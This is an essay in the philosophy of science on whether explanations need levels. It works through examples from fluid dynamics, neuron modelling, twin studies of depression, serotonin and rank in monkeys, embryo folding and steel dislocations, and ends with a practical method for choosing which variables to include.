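Engineers can explain most of what happens in a water pipe without mentioning molecules. In the Navier–Stokes equations, the molecules matter only through the fluid's density ρ and its viscosity μ, which measures how strongly it resists flowing. For a fluid moving at average speed v through a smooth pipe of diameter D, even these two affect the pattern of flow only through a single quantity, the Reynolds number:

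Re = ρvD/μ

Flow through a pipe is smooth when its Reynolds number is below about 2,000 and breaks up into eddies when the number is well above that. Water moving at 1 metre per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 20,000. Air consists of different molecules and is about 800 times less dense, but at 15 metres per second in the same pipe it has about the same Reynolds number, and its eddies follow the same statistical pattern. This is close to a perfect case of conditional irrelevance, because once the Reynolds number is fixed, the kind of molecule does not affect the pattern.

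Woodward notes, following the philosopher Robert Batterman, that these equations are not enough to explain every effect. They take viscosity as given, so explaining why honey is more viscous than water requires chemistry. More than one size still matters even when molecules are ignored. The same equations cover eddies many metres across and the millimetre-sized ones in which viscosity turns the motion into heat.

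### One compartment or a thousand?

No single model of a nerve cell applies that widely. *Modeling Single-Neuron Dynamics and Computations* (Herz, Gollisch and colleagues, 2006) sorts models of the neuron into five kinds, from detailed reconstructions of its branches to "black boxes" that describe only how it responds to each stimulus.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is at the middle level. It has one compartment, meaning it treats voltage as the same throughout the cell. Models like this explain why some neurons fire in bursts and why others fire more slowly as a stimulus continues.

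One-compartment models of a neuron can't explain effects that depend on where signals arrive. For example, signals from four synapses (connections from other neurons) along one branch might take 1, 2, 3 and 4 milliseconds to reach the cell body. If the synapses are active one millisecond apart, starting with the farthest, all four signals arrive together and may make the cell fire. If the nearest is active first, the signals arrive after 1, 3, 5 and 7 milliseconds and may have little effect. Real signals also fade and spread out on the way, but a branch can respond differently to the two orders in roughly this way. In a one-compartment model, all four synapses are in the same place, so if they are equally strong, their order makes no difference.

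Modellers may need more than 1,000 compartments to follow an impulse as it travels back from the cell body into a complicated set of branches. Such models take a lot of computing and are too complex to analyse mathematically. But often a few compartments are enough. A model with three, for example, can explain how certain cells detect the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear.

Sometimes the best model of a neuron leaves out its physical structure. The response of one locust neuron to an approaching object depends roughly on the object's apparent size x multiplied by its angular speed y. The shape of the response suggests that the neuron multiplies by adding logarithms and then taking the exponential, since exp(log x + log y) = xy. A modeller can express this in two or three mathematical steps without describing ion channels.

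A coarse model can fail to show which cells are responsible for an effect. A motion-sensitive neuron in the fly adjusts its responses to the range of speeds the fly has recently seen. A black-box model describes this adjustment well, but Herz and colleagues point out that the adjustment may happen in the circuit that provides the neuron's input. Finding out requires modeling the larger system that includes this circuit, rather than describing the same system in more detail.

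### Eighteen risk factors for depression

Woodward's example of "causal leakage" between levels is much less like the water pipe. It is the 2006 model of major depression in men by Kenneth Kendler and colleagues, who interviewed 2,935 male twins from Virginia twice, at least a year apart. In the year before the second interview, 179 of the men (6.1%) had an episode of major depression.

The researchers used 18 risk factors to predict these episodes, arranged roughly in the order they occur in life. The first group included genetic risk and the loss of a parent in childhood, and the last included marital problems and recent stressful events. They estimated genetic risk from whether a man's twin and parents had ever been depressed, taking into account that identical twins share more of their genes than fraternal twins. They then looked for paths between factors, where a path means one factor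 helps predict another even after the analysis allows for the rest.

The best-fitting model had 76 paths and accounted for 49% of the variation in the men's liability to depression. Ten factors had direct paths to depression in the last year, including genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance misuse and marital problems. The two strongest were recent stressful events that the man had probably helped to bring about and those that he had not.

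Genetic risk also predicted eight other factors, including past traumas, substance misuse and difficulties in the last year. Part of the effect of a man's genes may therefore pass through events outside his body. His genes influence his temperament, his temperament helps get him into difficulties, and the difficulties make him depressed. An explanation limited to his brain would leave this out.

Woodward says that none of these factors makes the rest irrelevant. But in the model, one of his examples, the loss of a parent, affects depression only through later factors such as low self-esteem and substance misuse. According to the model, learning that a man had lost a parent would not improve a prediction of his depression if we already knew all the other factors, including genetic risk. A doctor who knew them could ignore the loss when predicting next year's episodes, but someone deciding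 whether to help bereaved children would still need to consider it.

The study's main weakness as evidence about causes is that the researchers did not intervene on any of the factors. They tried ten other orderings of the factors, and nine fitted the data worse. The tenth fitted slightly better, but it implied that low self-esteem, neuroticism and a lack of social support had caused the men to lose their parents. The researchers sensibly rejected it, but they had to rely on their knowledge of the world rather than on statistical fit.

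Which variables matter may also depend on who is studied. The researchers had found broadly similar pathways in an earlier study of women. But Psychiatric News' *Gender-Related Differences Found in Depression Etiology* reports that a later study by Kendler found sex differences in 11 of 20 risk factors. For example, divorce and social support mattered more for women, and drug abuse more for men.

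### Rank and serotonin in monkeys

Researchers can intervene on the social lives of monkeys in ways that would be unethical with people. In *Social and Environmental Influences on Blood Serotonin Concentrations in Monkeys*, Raleigh, McGuire and colleagues (1984) studied vervets, which live in groups with one dominant male. The dominant males had about twice as much serotonin in their blood as the subordinate males.

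To find out whether high serotonin led males to become dominant or dominance raised their serotonin, the researchers measured males before and after their rank changed, either naturally or because of an experiment, and temporarily isolated some from their groups. Serotonin rose in males that became dominant and fell in males that lost the position or were isolated. So a high level was a result of currently being the dominant male, not a permanent trait of certain animals.

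Raleigh and others tested the opposite direction in *Serotonergic mechanisms promote dominance acquisition in adult male vervet monkeys* (1991). They removed the dominant male from each of 12 groups with three adult males, then chose one of the remaining two at random and gave him a drug that either increased or reduced serotonin activity. Later they gave the same male a drug with the opposite effect. The treated male became dominant in every group while on a drug that increased serotonin activity, and his rival became dominant when the drug reduced it.

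The 1984 study showed that rank affects serotonin in the blood, nearly all of which is inside platelets, whereas the drugs presumably changed the monkeys' rank by acting on their brains. Serotonin doesn't pass from the blood into the brain, so these are two different variables, although using the word "serotonin" for both makes this easy to overlook. Establishing a loop like the one between voltage and conductance in a nerve cell would take further evidence that the two change together.

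The drugs' effect also depended on a social condition, the vacancy that the researchers had created. Their experiment is good evidence that serotonin can determine which of two subordinates fills an empty position, but it doesn't show whether a treated male could overthrow an established leader. Explaining one monkey's rise therefore requires both a chemical variable and a social one.

### Folding an embryo

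Sara Green and Robert Batterman think that researchers often have to combine scales like this, even in physics. In *Biology meets Physics* (2016), they reject the common assumption that enough detail about small-scale processes would always let someone describe large-scale behaviour from the bottom up. They call the difficulty of doing this the "tyranny of scales". Materials and tissues behave differently at different scales, so researchers use a different model for each scale and have to take some of one model's inputs from another.

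Information from a larger scale often enters as a boundary condition, which specifies what happens at the edges of the region that an equation covers. Suppose a row of 10 cells behaves like a row of springs. Each cell is 10 micrometres long and has a tension of k(length − resting length), where k is its stiffness. Proteins inside the cells then contract and reduce each resting length to 7 micrometres. If the ends of the row are free, every cell shortens to 7 micrometres and there is no tension. If the surrounding tissue holds the ends 100 micrometres apart, no cell shortens, and each has a tension of 3k. The equation for each cell is the same in both cases, but the cell's length depends on a fact about the whole row.

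Similarly, about three hours after a fruit fly lays an egg, around 1,000 cells along the embryo's underside contract their outer surfaces, become wedge-shaped and fold inwards to form a long furrow. The cells narrow mainly across the furrow, because the tissue resists shortening along the length of the embryo. In 2017 Soline Chanet and colleagues altered the tissue's shape genetically and mechanically, and found that its shape helps determine the direction in which the cells pull. Large-scale forces can also switch on genes. In 2003 Emmanuel Farge briefly squeezed early fly embryos by 10%, and the gene *twist*, which at that stage is normally active only in cells on the underside, became active all the way round the embryo.

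These are good cases of downward causation in Woodward's sense. They also fit Gross and Green's more general claim that the properties of a whole living system constrain processes at smaller scales.

A reductionist can reply that other cells hold the ends of the row in place. A model of every cell in the embryo would not need to take that boundary condition from a larger scale, so whether a model needs to do so depends partly on how much of the embryo it includes. This seems right, but the full model would still contain the distance between the ends, and changing that distance would still change the length of each cell.

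### Why steel rails don't shatter

Alexander Franklin gives a more detailed reductionist answer in Robertson and Wilson's collection. Franklin accepts that purely bottom-up modelling often fails and discusses a case that Batterman and the philosopher Mark Wilson use against reduction.

If someone calculated how much stress a small, perfectly regular patch of iron atoms could withstand and then scaled up the result, they would predict that steel rails are much more brittle than they are. Real steel contains dislocations, which are lines along which the atoms are out of step with their neighbours. When something strikes the rail, the dislocations move and absorb energy that would otherwise break the bonds between atoms. Cementite, a hard compound of iron and carbon, blocks dislocations, which can make the steel there brittle. A model that goes straight from atoms to rails by averaging leaves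 all of this out. McKenzie considers finding an intermediate scale like this one, where new, weakly interacting objects appear, a key step in studying complex systems.

Franklin's reply is that atoms can explain why dislocations are such useful things to include in a model. Two effects compete. The energy cost of atoms being out of place tends to make a dislocation narrower, while the strain in the crystal on either side tends to make it wider. The balance between them gives it a stable width that depends on few details. A standard model also gives the stress needed to move it:

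σ = [2G/(1 − ν)] exp[−2πd/((1 − ν)b)]

G and ν describe how the material responds to being deformed, d is the distance between the layers of atoms that slide past each other, and b is the size of the step that a dislocation makes as it passes. The formula includes almost nothing else about the atoms. If ν is 0.3, reducing d/b from 1 to 0.6 makes the stress about 36 times as large. Dislocations move fairly easily in metals, where d/b is high, but ceramics have a low d/b and tend to break before dislocations move.

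So for Franklin, reductionism is a bad method for building models but may still be true of the world. We test whether it is true one case at a time, by asking whether smaller-scale facts explain why the larger-scale variables work.

I think this is a convincing account of steel, and it doesn't conflict with downward causation. The way a smith cools a sword still affects the grains and cracks inside it, and Franklin's kind of explanation would help us understand why such an effect is reliable. It is less clear how far the approach extends. For an embryo, someone would have to explain in terms of proteins and cells why a tissue's stiffness and shape are enough to predict how it folds. Nobody has such an explanation for marital problems and depression.

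### Do investigators need levels at all?

Like sceptics about levels, Franklin thinks scientific explanations don't divide into neat layers. Markus Eronen would talk only of scale and composition instead of levels. Angela Potochnik, in a chapter of Robertson and Wilson's collection, wants philosophers to stop talking about levels of explanation.

Franklin retells one of Potochnik's examples, about oaks and squirrels. An oak is about 100 times as tall as a squirrel, but how fast oaks spread depends heavily on squirrels carrying off their acorns. Oaks also produce their acorns in large bursts in certain years, a pattern that evolved partly because squirrels eat so many. Only a population of squirrels eats enough to have this effect. A squirrel is below a tree if levels depend on size, but squirrels are not parts of trees, and it is hard to say whether a population of squirrels is above or below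 a single oak.

Potochnik also argues that neuroscientists, geneticists and sociologists who study aggression mostly study different causes of it. Genes affect the pathways in a brain but aren't components of them, and a violent neighbourhood is another cause. Philosophers tend to assume, wrongly in Potochnik's view, that explanations from different sciences describe the same thing in more or less detail. Potochnik therefore recommends that investigators look for outside influences as well as smaller parts.

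This describes the depression study well. Kendler's results don't depend on whether marital problems are at a higher level than low self-esteem, and ranking the 18 factors by level would be a waste of time.

A level is the amount of detail a modeller chooses to include, not a feature of the pipe or the neuron. A fluid's pressure and the motion of its molecules are not separate influences, and a neuron model with 1,000 compartments describes the same cell as a model with one. The modeller has to make this choice whether we call it one of "level" or "grain". Scale and composition don't quite cover it, because a Reynolds number is neither a size nor a whole with parts.

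### Scarlet or red?

Laura Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's theory of causation can't determine which level of detail is best for an explanation. Suppose a pigeon will peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. Woodward has said that "the card was red" is a better explanation than "the card was scarlet", because a cause should be proportional to its effect, which roughly means that each change in the cause goes with a change in the effect.

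Franklin-Hall replies that this depends on what the alternative to scarlet is. If the variable has only the values "scarlet" and "cyan", the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the variable matches the pecking perfectly and the explanation in terms of scarlet is proportional too.

Woodward could require the variable to cover every way in which the effect might come about. That rules out scarlet or cyan, but it makes the variable too broad. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated part of its brain. The best variable would then be "red card, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". Similarly, we could no longer explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes. We would have to say there had been a boom in foxes, a flood, an influenza outbreak or an earthquake.

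We could also require the relation between cause and effect to hold in a wide range of background conditions. But we can satisfy this by building the conditions into the variable, as in "a red card with the lights on, or food with enough air circulating to carry its smell". The result meets all three requirements but is useless as an explanation. Franklin-Hall concludes that there must be a further restriction on which variables are allowed. It might come from metaphysics, if some properties are more natural than others, or from what people can control.

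Woodward's more recent position is less exposed to this objection, because it doesn't claim that coarse explanations are better than detailed ones. But the long list of ways to make a pigeon peck also passes the test of conditional irrelevance, since the pigeon pecks whichever item on the list occurs.

Looking at a variable's other effects gives a partial answer. Food, tickling and red cards all make this pigeon peck, but only food makes it gain weight. The temperature of a gas helps to explain its pressure, how fast it conducts heat and whether it will condense. Interventions matter too. People can change the temperature of a gas without choosing an arrangement of its molecules, but nobody can bring about "red card, or food, or tickling" without choosing one of the three. These considerations favour some variables over others but don't identify a single best one. The detail needed can depend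 on what someone wants to do, and a farmer who wants the rabbits back needs to know whether the problem was foxes or a flood. I doubt we should expect a theory of causation to do more than this.

### How to decide what to include

A practical method starts with the effect. Suppose the tenant complains that the bed by the window is cold, although the thermostat reads 20 degrees. The effect is the temperature at the bed at night. Even a good explanation of the room's average temperature might not explain it.

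The next step is to find out which variables change that effect when someone intervenes on them. The tenant can close the curtains, move the bed or ask the landlord to turn up the dial. At this stage it doesn't matter what level any of these variables belongs to.

The next step is to test whether finer detail adds anything. A fan that mixes the air can warm the bed while the average temperature stays at 20 degrees, so the explanation has to include where the warm air is. But if the air around the bed stays at 16 degrees, the bed is just as cold however the molecules are arranged, so there is no reason to include their arrangement.

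The same test works in the other direction. While the dial stays at 20, the landlord's worries about the price of gas don't affect tonight's temperature, so an explanation of tonight's cold can leave them out. An explanation of next month's temperature may need them, because they may lead the landlord to turn the dial down. A level belongs in the explanation only if its variables still make a difference when the variables already included are held fixed.

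This method can fail if nobody thinks of the detail that matters, as with steel before anyone knew about dislocations. A surprising failure is therefore a reason to look again at what the model leaves out. Repeating the tests in different conditions also helps, since a drug that determines which monkey fills a vacancy might do nothing in a group that already has a leader. Many of the tests are impossible for depression. Doctors can run trials of treatments for substance misuse or marital problems, but to study the loss of a parent they have to compare people who differ in many other ways.
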